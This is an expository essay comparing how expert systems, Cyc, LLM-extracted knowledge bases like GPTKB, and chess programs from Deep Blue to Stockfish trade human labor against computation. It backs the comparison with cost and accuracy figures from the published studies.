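*Capturing expertise by rule induction*, by Bloomfield of Britain's Open University, examined Expert-Ease, a commercial program descended from ID3 that could handle up to about 300 examples. Bloomfield doubted that Michie had removed the bottleneck, since experts who cannot explain the basis of their skill may also be unable to choose examples that capture it. The experts also have to supply the attributes and their possible values. One extra example can produce a quite different tree. An irrelevant attribute may also separate the training examples perfectly by accident. For example, if every patient in the training set has a different age, age alone separates the sick from the healthy.

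Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten points on a plane, four of which lay on the line where X equals Y. A person sees the rule at once. Expert-Ease could compare X or Y only with fixed numbers, so it cut the plane into rectangular blocks labeled "yes" and "no". Any new point got the label of its block, whether or not it was on the line.

Bratko and Michie replied in *Some comments on rule induction* that experts do regularly supply good examples, and cited the soybean result of 83% against over 99%. Later programs could detect irrelevant attributes like age if they had enough examples. As for the line, no rule, learned or written by hand, can express more than its language allows. They disclosed that Michie was a director of the company that developed and sold Expert-Ease.

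The reply on examples is reasonable, although a single experiment with the problems described above is weak support for a general claim. The reply on the line is less convincing. A person writing rules who finds no way to express "X equals Y" will notice and add the comparison to the language, whereas Expert-Ease could only keep cutting smaller blocks. Bratko and Michie say that learning programs help experts notice where an attribute is missing, which seems right, but an expert still has to think of the attribute.

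### Fourteen students

Ben-David and Mandel ran an experiment with more subjects and less built-in knowledge. They asked business students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers, each with scores on a five-point scale for content, teaching method, ability to interest students, and attitude toward them. The students then wrote IF–THEN rules describing how they had graded. Most finished the grading in under 20 minutes, or about 12 seconds per lecturer, but took more than an hour to write the rules. The students wrote an average of 13 rules each.

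For each student, the experimenters fitted three models to 70% of the grades and tested the models and the student's own rules on the other 30%. They scored each by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual grades.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.34 |
| Regression (a weighted sum of the scores) | 0.57 |
| OLM, a method that compares new cases with stored ones | 0.59 |
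| Student's own rules | 1.36 |

These averages are calculated from the fourteen individual results. The printed averages are all slightly lower, apparently because somebody divided by 15 instead of 14, but the order is the same. The neural network beat the rules for every student, and plain regression beat them for 13 of the 14. The rules also did worse than a program that always gave the average grade, which would have had an error of about 0.98 because the grades had a standard deviation of 0.99.

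The students did strikingly badly at describing their own decisions, made minutes before. But the result probably exaggerates the weakness of expert systems, and Ben-David and Mandel are careful about this. The students were not experts, the lecturers were imaginary, and the task had only four attributes. The students also never revised their rules. They could have fixed many of the wrong predictions if they had seen them, and XCON itself became useful only after months of corrections. Only 14 of the 39 students who did the grading also completed the rules to their own satisfaction, so the results cover only the more persistent ones.

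### Marking noun phrases

Two studies at Johns Hopkins University give the best measurements of labor. The task was to mark base noun phrases, which are noun phrases that contain no other noun phrases. In "The man ran", a program should bracket "The man". Both studies used newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a large collection of sentences whose grammar people had marked by hand.

The score is the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of the program's phrases that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct phrases that it finds):

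F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a program marks 10 phrases, 8 of them correctly, in a text that has 12, its precision is 80%, its recall is 67%, and its F-measure is 73%.

In the first study, *Man vs. Machine*, Brill and Ngai had 11 students write rules while looking at 25,000 words of marked text. The students could run their rules at any time and see the mistakes in color. On average, they spent about six hours and wrote 36 rules. The best three scored 88.0 to 88.4, and the worst scored 80.6. A learning program scored 89.0 with the same 25,000 words and 92.0 with 200,000 words, from which it learned 500 rules.

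The machine did better almost entirely because of phrases with rare patterns. On patterns that occurred at least six times in the training text, the top three students and the machine each found about 94% of the phrases. On rarer patterns, the machine found 63% and the students 55%. A rule that fixes two or three mistakes is hardly worth a person's time, but a program can write hundreds of such rules. Brill and Ngai thought the students had done well for beginners who cost about $40 each in labor, and they questioned the claim that machine learning makes it easier to move to new languages and subjects.

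That comparison left out the labor of marking the text. Ngai and Yarowsky measured that labor in *Rule Writing or Annotation*. Seven computer science graduate students with no formal training in linguistics marked noun phrases in sentences, and a program learned from their markings. They took about 15 minutes to learn the conventions. Another 17 students wrote rules. Both groups had 100 correctly marked sentences to consult.

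The annotators (people who mark examples for a learning program) did not work through the text in order. They used active learning, in which the program chooses the examples it would learn most from. It works as follows:

1. A person marks some sentences, here the first 100.
2. The program trains three models, each on a different part of the marked sentences.
3. All three models mark every sentence that no person has marked yet.
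4. The program looks for the sentences on which the models disagree most. For each pair of models, it computes 1 minus the F-measure of one model's markings against the other's, and adds up the results. If the three F-measures for a sentence are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the disagreement is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7.
5. A person marks the 50 sentences with the highest disagreement, and the program returns to the second step.

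If the models agree on a sentence, the program can probably predict its markings from what it has already seen, so having a person mark the sentence would add no new information. In a simulation with the Treebank's own markings, active learning reached the same score with about half as much text.

The annotators each worked through 500 sentences in ten rounds that averaged 17 minutes, or 170 minutes in total, and the computer took about three minutes to choose each new batch. If they would have needed 1,000 sentences without active learning, it saved each of them nearly three hours, worth $34 at the $12 an hour that Ngai and Yarowsky assumed. At their rate of 24 cents an hour for machine time, the whole session used about 80 cents' worth. This is the clearest exchange of compute for labor in any of these experiments, but it relies on the simulation, and sentences that are hard for the models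 may also take people longer.

The rule writers took between 1.5 and 9 hours, with an average of 5. Ngai and Yarowsky gave them an advantage by comparing only the best six of the 17 rule writers with all seven annotators. The annotators' systems still scored higher for the same amount of human time. The difference was statistically significant at 100 minutes and up to at least two and a half hours. After that, the rule writers' results varied too much to be sure of a difference, although the annotators' average stayed ahead. The annotators' own accuracy limited their systems. Measured against the Treebank, the annotators scored between 84 and 93, and each system scored close to the person who had trained it.

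Their cost model adds up the money:

cost = setup + (correct sentences × cost of each) + hours × (wage + machine cost per hour)

(The paper prints a plus sign where the first multiplication sign should be, apparently by mistake.) An hour of annotation cost $12.24 and an hour of rule writing $12.12. Computing accounted for 2% of the annotation cost and 1% of the rule-writing cost, so for equal hours the choice depended almost entirely on which method made better use of people's time. Ngai and Yarowsky left the cost of the 100 correct sentences as an unknown, *x*, because they did not know what professional annotation would cost in a new language.

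These measurements also help settle the question Brill and Ngai left open. At 25 words a sentence, the annotators would need about 5.7 hours to mark 25,000 words, or 1,000 sentences. Brill and Ngai's students spent almost exactly as long on their rules, and they needed the marked text as well. Marking the larger set of 200,000 words would take about 45 hours and add three points to the score. These estimates assume markings of Treebank quality, which the graduate students did not always achieve.

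Ngai and Yarowsky expected annotation to outperform rule writing by more in larger projects. Several people can annotate different sentences and pool their work, but two lists of rules are hard to merge because each rule acts on the output of the ones before it. Annotated text also stays useful when someone invents a better learning algorithm. This advantage has mattered a great deal, and companies still pay people to label data for large language models.

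### What stayed with people

In these experiments, experts made decisions without having to explain them, and a small amount of computing turned those decisions into rules. This saved some labor, but people still had to supply the answers, for example by diagnosing 307 plants or marking 500 sentences, unless the answers were already on file or a computer could work them out, as it can for a chess endgame with few pieces.

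People also still decided what the program should look at. Pathologists and computer scientists chose the soybean descriptors, and the lecturers' four attributes summarized a questionnaire that students filled out after every course. Even the noun-phrase learner considered what its designers had chosen, which was the three words on either side of each word, along with their parts of speech. Michie knew of no source for such choices except the specialist. He thought experts found this part easy, because they know which measurements matter even when they cannot say how they combine them. He also thought a few useless measurements do no harm, because the algorithm ignores them. A missing measurement is a worse problem, as Bloomfield's line shows.

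Better organization also made writing rules by hand faster. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, describe a thyroid diagnosis system with about 650 rules that had become difficult to maintain. In a new version, experts corrected a mistake by attaching an exception to the old rule, which they left unchanged. The exception could affect only cases that had previously fallen under that rule, so the expert had far fewer old cases to check. The rate of rule writing rose from about two a day to ten an hour. The new version's 550 rules would take 275 days at the old rate and 55 hours at the new one. The speedup may be smaller for a new system, since the developers were rebuilding one whose knowledge they already had.

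An expert who writes rules this way can also add a descriptor when two patients look identical in the records but need different diagnoses, which a learning program with a fixed list of descriptors can't do. Gaines and Compton therefore suggest writing rules by hand while data are scarce and it is unclear which descriptors matter, then switching to learning once the descriptors are settled and there are plenty of cases.

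## Cyc and the cost of writing down common knowledge

The programs described so far each covered one narrow subject, such as computer parts or soybean diseases, and lacked knowledge that every child has, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought this gap made expert systems brittle and expensive, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project to write down such common knowledge by hand. Cyc began at MCC, a research consortium of American companies, and moved to its own company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s.

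Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that large programs take too much labor to write and fail on problems their builders did not foresee. They planned to spend the next decade building a large store of facts and rules of thumb about the everyday world. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, argued that a program in an unexpected situation needs to fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant subject. For example, if a nurse types 380 °C instead of 38.0, the pneumonia program from the first section treats the patient as feverish, because nobody gave it a rule that living people are cooler than boiling water.

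### Why hand entry came first

Lenat was already known for his work in machine learning. AM, the program he wrote for his PhD, used rules of thumb to look for new mathematical ideas, and its successor, Eurisko, won tournaments with unconventional tactics. Both made promising discoveries early, then stopped making them as they exhausted the rules they had started with. Lenat concluded that a program needs a lot of knowledge before it can learn much more.

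Reading poses the same difficulty. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." The wet head must be the horse's because barns don't have heads, a fact that writers leave unstated. A program that lacked this fact would misread the sentence, and it could hardly learn the fact from text that omits it.

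Lenat therefore wanted people to enter common knowledge until the program could read for itself, and planned to make the switch ten years after the start. Lenat (1995) still described the hand-entered knowledge as a critical mass that would let language understanding and machine learning take over from the mid-1990s onward. He recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success" but saw no alternative.

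### From a sentence to an assertion

Cyc's knowledge engineers, whom the company calls ontologists, searched random pieces of text for places where the writer relies on the reader's common sense. A sentence about a horse, for example, might rely on the reader knowing that horses have heads and barns don't. The ontologist then generalizes the statement as far as it stays true by default, here to something like "animals have heads", and writes it in CycL, a logical language. In logical form, "people love their children" becomes "for any x and y, if x is a person and x is the parent of y, then x loves y".

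One sentence leads to many assertions. The ontologist also records that anything with a head normally has only one, that two horses don't share a head, and that a horse keeps the same head all its life. If the ontologist enters "different horses don't share a leg", a software tool suggests broader versions until the ontologist stops at "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Another tool points out existing assertions that contradict the new one. Often both are true in different contexts, and Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts to separate such assertions. Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real one.

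### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Lenat and Marcus work through a case in which a person sees their daughter take her first step, and somebody asks whether the person is smiling. The program assumes the opposite, that the person is not smiling, and combines its statements until it reaches a contradiction:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so this person loves this daughter.
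2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, so the daughter has accomplished something significant.
3. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows about the accomplishment.
4. Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes people happy, so the person is happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

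The program then answers yes and can print the steps as its explanation. But the steps are only a strong argument for the answer, because most of the premises have exceptions. If a chain uses ten rules that each hold 95% of the time, independently of one another, the conclusion holds about 60% of the time.

This kind of reasoning is slow in a language as expressive as CycL, so Cycorp used its engineers' labor to reduce run-time compute. They wrote more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs, up from 20 in 1989. One stores every "is located in" relation in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of following dozens of links. When Cyc was too slow for a new application, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of steps, and often turned the answer into another specialized program. Cyc also had a general theorem prover for problems the other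 programs could not handle. Lenat switched it off after discovering that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

### A forecast made in person-years

*Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a set of University of Mannheim lecture slides, gives the early estimate as 350 person-years and 250,000 rules, and also gives the totals for June 2017. The 2002 figures in the table are from a magazine article of that year, and the 2023 figures are from Lenat and Marcus.

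| Date | Person-years | Money | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 350 | not given | 250,000 |
| 2002 | 600 | $60 million | not given |
| June 2017 | about 1,000 | $120 million | 21 million |
| 2023 | 2,000 | not given | tens of millions |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. Lenat and Marcus describe a project of about 50 people, who would have added only 300 person-years in six years, so either the 2017 figure is too low or the 2023 figure is too high. (The slides also have Cyc ending in 2017. In fact only OpenCyc, the free version, closed then.)

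The forecast implies 714 rules per person-year, or just under three per working day, which is the pace Quinlan thought typical of interviews with specialists. Cyc's staff worked much faster, averaging 21,000 assertions per person-year, or 84 a day, according to the 2017 figures. Part of the difference is probably that many assertions, such as "a horse is an animal", are simpler than a rule, and part is due to the tools.

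Lenat underestimated how much knowledge Cyc would need. Cyc took three to six times the labor he had forecast, but by 2017 it had 84 times as many assertions as he had forecast. At the pace he assumed, these would have taken about 29,000 person-years. Turing's estimate of sixty workers had the same weakness, because he too multiplied a reasonable working speed by a guess about size. Forecasts in person-years can go wrong in this way, as forecasts in operations can.

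Cyc kept closer to its budget than to its timetable. In 1994 it had about a million assertions, four times the forecast, but the planned switch to automatic learning did not happen. In 2023 Cycorp's staff still checked every assertion by hand before adding it, and Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc's understanding of English was often not good enough.

### What one fact costs

Paulheim (2018), in *How much is a triple?*, estimated the cost per fact of several knowledge bases. A triple is a fact in three parts, subject, relation and object, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). The calculation divides the cost of a knowledge base by the number of facts in it. For Cyc, that is

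$120 million / 21 million assertions = $5.71 per assertion.

His estimates for hand-made knowledge bases run from $2 to $6 per fact. The low end comes from volunteer entry, as in Freebase, which Google bought in 2010 and later shut down. Because volunteers are unpaid, this figure depends on how their time is valued. At the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, $2 pays for about 17 minutes of work.

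Extracting a knowledge base with a program costs 1 to 15 cents per fact. DBpedia and YAGO, for example, take most of their facts from the summary boxes in Wikipedia articles. An assertion in Cyc therefore cost 38 to 570 times as much as an extracted fact. Most of the extraction cost is for writing the program, and it doesn't include the work of the volunteers who wrote Wikipedia.

Counting facts also undervalues Cyc, because one general assertion can replace many specific ones. Stating separately that mice are not moose, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, would take about 50 million statements. Cyc's ontologists instead linked the program to the standard biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. At $5.71, that rule costs about a hundred-thousandth of a cent per pair.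 Lenat and Marcus say that generalizations like this kept the project to a few million hours of work instead of a trillion.

### Facts taken out of language models

Since 2024 a group based in Dresden has been building knowledge bases by asking a language model for everything it can state about the world. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) started with the engineer Vannevar Bush. They asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about him as subject-predicate-object triples, had it pick out the named things in its answers (such as MIT, where he worked), and repeated the process for each one. They called the result GPTKB. The researchers stopped after ten rounds, as *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) notes, so the model could probably have produced more.

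The group repeated the exercise with newer models, using GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), then GPT-5.1 and a smaller, cheaper model in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026). The accuracy figures below come from automatic judges that compared 1,000 sampled triples with web pages. The judges rated the rest of each sample plausible or implausible because the pages neither clearly confirmed nor contradicted those triples.

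| | GPTKB (2024) | GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPTKB 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Subjects and other named things | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Fees for using the models | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| Fees per true triple | $0.00011 | $0.00019 | $0.00020 |

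The fees per true triple are at least 50 times lower than Paulheim's cheapest figure, but the comparison understates the cost of using language models because his figures for extraction include the labor of writing the programs and the fees do not. If the pipeline for GPTKB 2.0 took one person-year at $200,000, labor alone cost half a cent per triple, or about 29 times the fees. The fees also leave out the cost of training the models, though their developers spread that over many other uses.

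In 2024 the group estimated that a run with GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, would cost about $825,000, assuming that a larger model would produce proportionally more facts. Eight months later, a run with GPT-4.1 cost less than a fiftieth of that. The group had chosen to stop that run after ten rounds, so its cost depended on how much they decided to collect as well as on the price of compute.

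Some of the improvement in accuracy comes from better labeling. A triple about "Munich" may concern the city or the 2005 film, and the first two versions gave only the name. GPTKB 2.0 adds a short description to each subject. A judge that did not see the descriptions rated only 80% of the triples true and 7.7% false (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026). The 80% is probably the fairer comparison with the previous year's 75.5%, but users do get the higher accuracy because the descriptions are part of the product.

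Human checkers found 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples true and 2% false. That accuracy is close to YAGO's, which is above 95%, but short of the 99% Google wanted for its Knowledge Vault. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) reports that Knowledge Vault stayed out of production partly because it missed that target. If 0.5% to 2% of the 38.4 million triples are false, they contain roughly 190,000 to 770,000 unidentified false facts.

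### Errors that hand entry avoids

The early versions had errors that an ontologist would be unlikely to make. The 2024 model invented characters by counting upward, such as Agent 71 and Agent 72. It listed the river Elbe under five names and gave it two different lengths. Of 318,000 triples naming somebody's spouse, only 8,000 had a matching triple in the other direction. In Cyc, one hand-written rule, that if x is married to y then y is married to x, would add the missing triples.

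GPTKB 2.0 fixes much of the duplication by showing the model similar existing entries before it adds a new one. A version without this step lists 365 members of the Eurozone, and GPTKB 2.0 lists 30. There are actually 21, and the researchers blame the excess partly on confusion between countries and their governments. When the program treats two different names as meaning the same thing, it is still wrong about 9% of the time.

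Cyc can show where each assertion came from, while triples in GPTKB 2.0 carry no references. A user can see why the program kept two people called Smith apart, but can't see any evidence for the birthplace listed for either. Its knowledge also stops at the model's training date, and *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found that its focus and biases differ considerably from those of existing knowledge bases. GPTKB 2.0 has 86,000 entries connected with the United States and 1,000 with China.

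People also make errors when they enter knowledge by hand, and Lenat and Marcus give no error rate for Cyc. Cycorp's ontologists also wrote almost exclusively general rules, since Cyc can look up ordinary facts online. GPTKB was much cheaper to make, but it mostly contains ordinary facts about people, films and companies, which Cycorp had mostly chosen not to enter.

### Wrong method, or too little of it?

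Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called Cyc a "catastrophic failure" in 2015 because it needed endless data entry and could not develop on its own. Others had doubted it much earlier. *Doug Lenat*, a profile subtitled "a twenty year bet", mentions critics who thought Lenat was following classical AI into a dead end.

Language models have since provided the best evidence for this view. Lenat argued that machines could not learn much from text until people gave them common sense by hand. Language models learned from text without that preparation, and a current chatbot handles the wet horse example correctly. Writers may never state that barns have no heads, but a model can learn this from enough text because the text mentions horses' heads and not barns' heads.

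That route was unaffordable in 1984. At the $300,000 assumed earlier for a VAX, a dollar bought about 5 × 10⁸ operations. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost $600 trillion at VAX prices, or around fifty times the world's annual output at the time. Lenat wrote that he saw no alternative to hand entry, and he was right about the 1980s. He did not foresee how cheap the alternative would become while his staff were still entering knowledge by hand.

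The other view is that Cyc stopped short of a useful scale. Lenat and Marcus concede that its knowledge "is often not deep and broad enough", and Cycorp could not fix this simply by hiring more people, because larger teams generally got less done in total. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) also points to things that machine learning did badly, such as explaining its results and telling causes from correlations. Cyc did useful work of this kind in a project with the Cleveland Clinic, where it took statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases and looked for a chain of causes behind each. One chain ended in early osteoporosis and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' records.

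This defense is difficult to test, because nobody can say what scale would have been enough. The forecast was 250,000 rules, but neither a million assertions nor 21 million brought the change Lenat expected. A larger Cyc might have been a better tool for jobs like the one in Cleveland, but there is little reason to think it would have started learning by itself.

### What language models could take from Cyc

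In his last months, Lenat worked on how Cyc and language models could help each other. He and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing language models, finished an essay on the subject in July 2023, a month before Lenat died. They wanted Cyc to check a chatbot's answers and supply sources and reasons for them. They also proposed having Cyc derive millions or billions of common-sense statements for training language models. A language model could in turn translate ordinary text into CycL, and Cyc could correct and store the translation.

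Lenat and Marcus tested translation into CycL on a small scale by asking GPT-3 to write a question about whether a person had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular day. The answer looked nearly right at first, but it had the date touching the object. They thought it might still be easier for Cyc to repair such an attempt than to translate the sentence from scratch. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3, so translation is probably no longer the hard part.

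The cost of checking is harder to cut if people have to do it. Checking the triples in GPTKB 2.0 at one minute each would take 640,000 hours, or 320 person-years, nearly as much as Lenat's original forecast for the whole of Cyc. At $200,000 a person-year, that would cost $64 million, or $1.67 per triple, which is close to Paulheim's figure for volunteers. The automatic judge is far cheaper, and on its own sample it came within two percentage points of the human checkers.

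## Chess programs from Deep Blue to AlphaZero and Stockfish

Chess programs are easier to compare than knowledge bases like Cyc and GPTKB because they all do the same job and chess has a single scale of playing strength. Programmers have also built chess programs with very different mixes of human knowledge and computation.

That scale is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human players. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half a point, is

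S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. The same formula can be used to calculate a rating difference from results. Volunteers develop Stockfish, a free chess program. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* (2020) describes a test of a new version against the old one. In 60,000 games, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 63.0%, which corresponds to a lead of 93 points.

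### Search and evaluation

A chess program searches by playing out possible moves and replies in memory. It evaluates each position it reaches with a number for how good it is for White. Suppose White has two possible moves, and Black's replies to the first lead to positions worth 0 and +3. Black will choose 0, so the first move is worth 0. If the program then finds that one of Black's replies to the second move leads to a position worth −2, it can reject the second move without checking the other replies, because Black can already hold White to −2. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning.

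A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so without pruning, searching one ply deeper (one move by one player) multiplies the work by about 35. Alpha-beta pruning, with good guesses about which moves to try first, reduces that factor to about six, the square root of 35. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) report in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scores roughly 80% of the available points, equivalent to a lead of about 240 Elo rating points. If the extra ply takes six times the work, each doubling of speed is worth roughly 90 Elo points.

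This rate is approximate and changes with depth. Earlier experiments suggested that each extra ply adds the same amount of strength at any search depth. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* calls those results misleading and attributes them to peculiarities of chess and chess programs.

In 1989 Hans Berliner and Carl Ebeling, who worked on the chess machine Hitech at Carnegie Mellon University, drew curves of equal playing strength on a graph of search speed against stored knowledge, to show how one could be traded for the other. Their colleague Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, generalized this tradeoff in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. He used "preparation" for the knowledge a player brings to the board and "deliberation" for the search it does there. A human master knows tens of thousands of patterns and looks at perhaps a hundred positions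 before moving, while Hitech knew far less and looked at tens of millions.

Both axes of these equal-performance curves describe the finished player, so they leave out the labor of writing down its knowledge and any compute used to learn it. Two programs with equally good evaluations and equal speed would sit at the same point, even if engineers had written one evaluation by hand and the other had been learned on thousands of processors.

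### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Most of its computing power came from 480 custom chess chips, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). At its peak it evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, the average time per move in a tournament game.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, originally wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, the computer champion of the early 1980s, ran a thousand times faster. Belle searched about 160,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue reached about a thousand times that speed. By the time of the final chips, however, the team cared less about speed than about fitting the whole evaluation onto each chip. They tried to include every evaluation term in the chess books and added terms for the known weaknesses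 of computers. A chip can calculate many terms at once, so the extra knowledge slowed Deep Blue much less than it would have slowed an ordinary program.

Deep Blue's evaluation function had roughly 8,000 features. One gave a rook about half the value of an open file (a column without pawns in the way, where rooks are strongest) if the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn and so might soon leave the file. This feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Experts found many other features by analyzing games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost, much as XCON's developers found new rules in its mistakes.

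Hsu began work on the chip in about 1991, and it took over three years. Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane worked on the rest of the program and on its predecessor, Deep Thought 2. Three people working from 1991 to the 1997 match comes to about 18 person-years, not counting the earlier machines, other IBM staff, or the grandmasters who advised the team. Deep Blue also used a database of grandmasters' games, which Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list among the reasons for its success. Part of the labor therefore went into chess knowledge, and part went into making search faster, as with Cyc's specialized reasoning programs.

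### AlphaZero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero to learn chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Given a position, a neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's connection strengths start out random, so at first it plays at random.

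To choose a move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each follows promising moves to a position it has not yet examined and applies the network there. Moves that turn out well get more simulations, so the number of simulations for each move is a better guide than the network's first guess. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error between its predicted result and the actual one, and to bring its move probabilities closer to the simulation counts. The improved network then plays more games, so the computation used for search gradually becomes knowledge stored in the network.

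The researchers gave AlphaZero some knowledge of chess, including the rules and an input shaped like the board. They based the amount of random exploration on the typical number of legal moves and declared a draw when a game ran too long. They did not give it an opening book or piece values.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) is the final version of the study. AlphaZero trained for about nine hours on 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips made for neural networks, and was ahead of the 2016 Stockfish after four. Each chip could do at most 9.2 × 10¹³ simple operations a second, so the run used up to 1.5 × 10²² operations, not counting 16 newer chips that adjusted the network. The preprint's figures of 44 million games and 40 milliseconds a move are consistent with this, since 5,000 chips at that pace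 would make four billion moves in nine hours, or a realistic 92 a game counting both sides.

In a match of 1,000 games against the 2016 Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, a lead of about 52 points. The preprint had reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses in 100 games, or 100 points. That match gave each side exactly one minute a move, and Stockfish only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. The later match used proper tournament time limits and is probably the better guide. (The preprint's rating formula has *e* where the standard one has 10, apparently by mistake.)

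Silver and colleagues emphasize that AlphaZero searched only a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish, 60,000 a second against 60 million, but it probably used more compute. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, which at three billion cycles a second each gave it about 2,200 cycles per position. AlphaZero had 44 cores and four TPUs, which allowed about six billion operations per position. On these figures, AlphaZero had nearly 3,000 times as much arithmetic available per second. The real ratio may be much lower, since a TPU seldom reaches its peak speed and a core can do several operations in a cycle. AlphaZero probably still used more arithmetic than Stockfish when it won with a tenth of the thinking time.

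Each program ran on the hardware it was designed for, which seems fair, but it meant that AlphaZero replaced hand-written knowledge with compute both in training and in every game. A three-hour game on four TPUs uses 12 TPU-hours and the training run used 45,000, so after 3,750 games AlphaZero would have used as much compute for playing as for training.

The labor is harder to count because Silver and colleagues, thirteen people in all, do not give their hours. If each spent three months on the project, at $200,000 a year, the labor cost $650,000. At a guessed price of a dollar per TPU-hour, the final training run cost $45,000. On those assumptions people were the larger expense, even for a system known for its heavy use of computing, though the $45,000 excludes several independent training runs and presumably many experiments. The labor estimate also leaves out the work on AlphaGo Zero,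 the company's Go program, from which AlphaZero inherited its method. But the same program learned three games, so its designers did not have to repeat their work for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, or for Go.

Go also allows a more direct measurement of the value of one piece of knowledge. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the rules of Go, so AlphaGo Zero's designers could make eight training positions out of each one. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry because chess doesn't have it. More self-play made up for the lost data, and AlphaZero still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

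### Stockfish

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat scored positions with a hand-written formula, a weighted sum of features such as piece values, mobility, king safety and pawn structure. Its developers also wrote many chess-specific rules for deciding which moves to search deeply and which to drop.

Those developers used Fishtest, a system in which volunteers' computers play the new version against the old one, to decide whether a change was an improvement. The test of 60,000 games, at 10 seconds a side plus a tenth of a second for each move, measured the lead to within about two points. Detecting an improvement of one point would take about a quarter of a million games. Hand-written evaluation, usually thought of as the alternative to compute, used a great deal of it here because machine time replaced the chess judgment needed to tell a good idea from a bad one.

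If each side makes sixty moves and uses all its time, 60,000 games take 530 core-hours. The developers then ran 40,000 longer games on eight cores, which took another 5,700 core-hours by the same estimate. At three cents a core-hour, the two tests together cost about $190, which is what a programmer earning $200,000 a year is paid for about two hours. Few developers could judge a change to within two points in that time, even if they played chess well.

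In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to replace the hand-written evaluation. The method, NNUE, came from shogi programs. Most neural networks are too slow for a program that looks at millions of positions a second, but this one saves work because a move changes only one or two pieces. Its first stage adds up a set of stored numbers for each piece on its square. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the numbers for the old square and adds those for the new one, without recalculating the other pieces' contributions.

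Even so, the network roughly halved Stockfish's search speed, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, and the new version was still 93 points stronger. At 90 points per doubling of speed, the better evaluation made up for the lost speed and added about as much again, so it was worth about as much as a computer four times as fast. This is a rough estimate, because the rate comes from programs of the 1990s. In the longer games, which gave each side about 16 times as much compute, the lead was 89 points, so the network's knowledge stayed about as valuable over that range.

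Stockfish's first networks learned from millions of positions scored by a moderately deep search. That search probably used Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, so the developers' chess knowledge passed into the network that replaced it. The network could still become more accurate than the old evaluation, because searching corrects some of its mistakes. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned to predict the result of a search without running one.

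Stockfish 12, the first release with a neural network, gained 130 Elo points in total (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, 2020). For a time, Stockfish used the network for positions where the sides had similar material and the faster hand-written evaluation for lopsided ones (*Stockfish NNUE*). By 2023 the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, roughly the gain from searching one ply deeper in 1997. The developers deleted it in August 2023, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration*.

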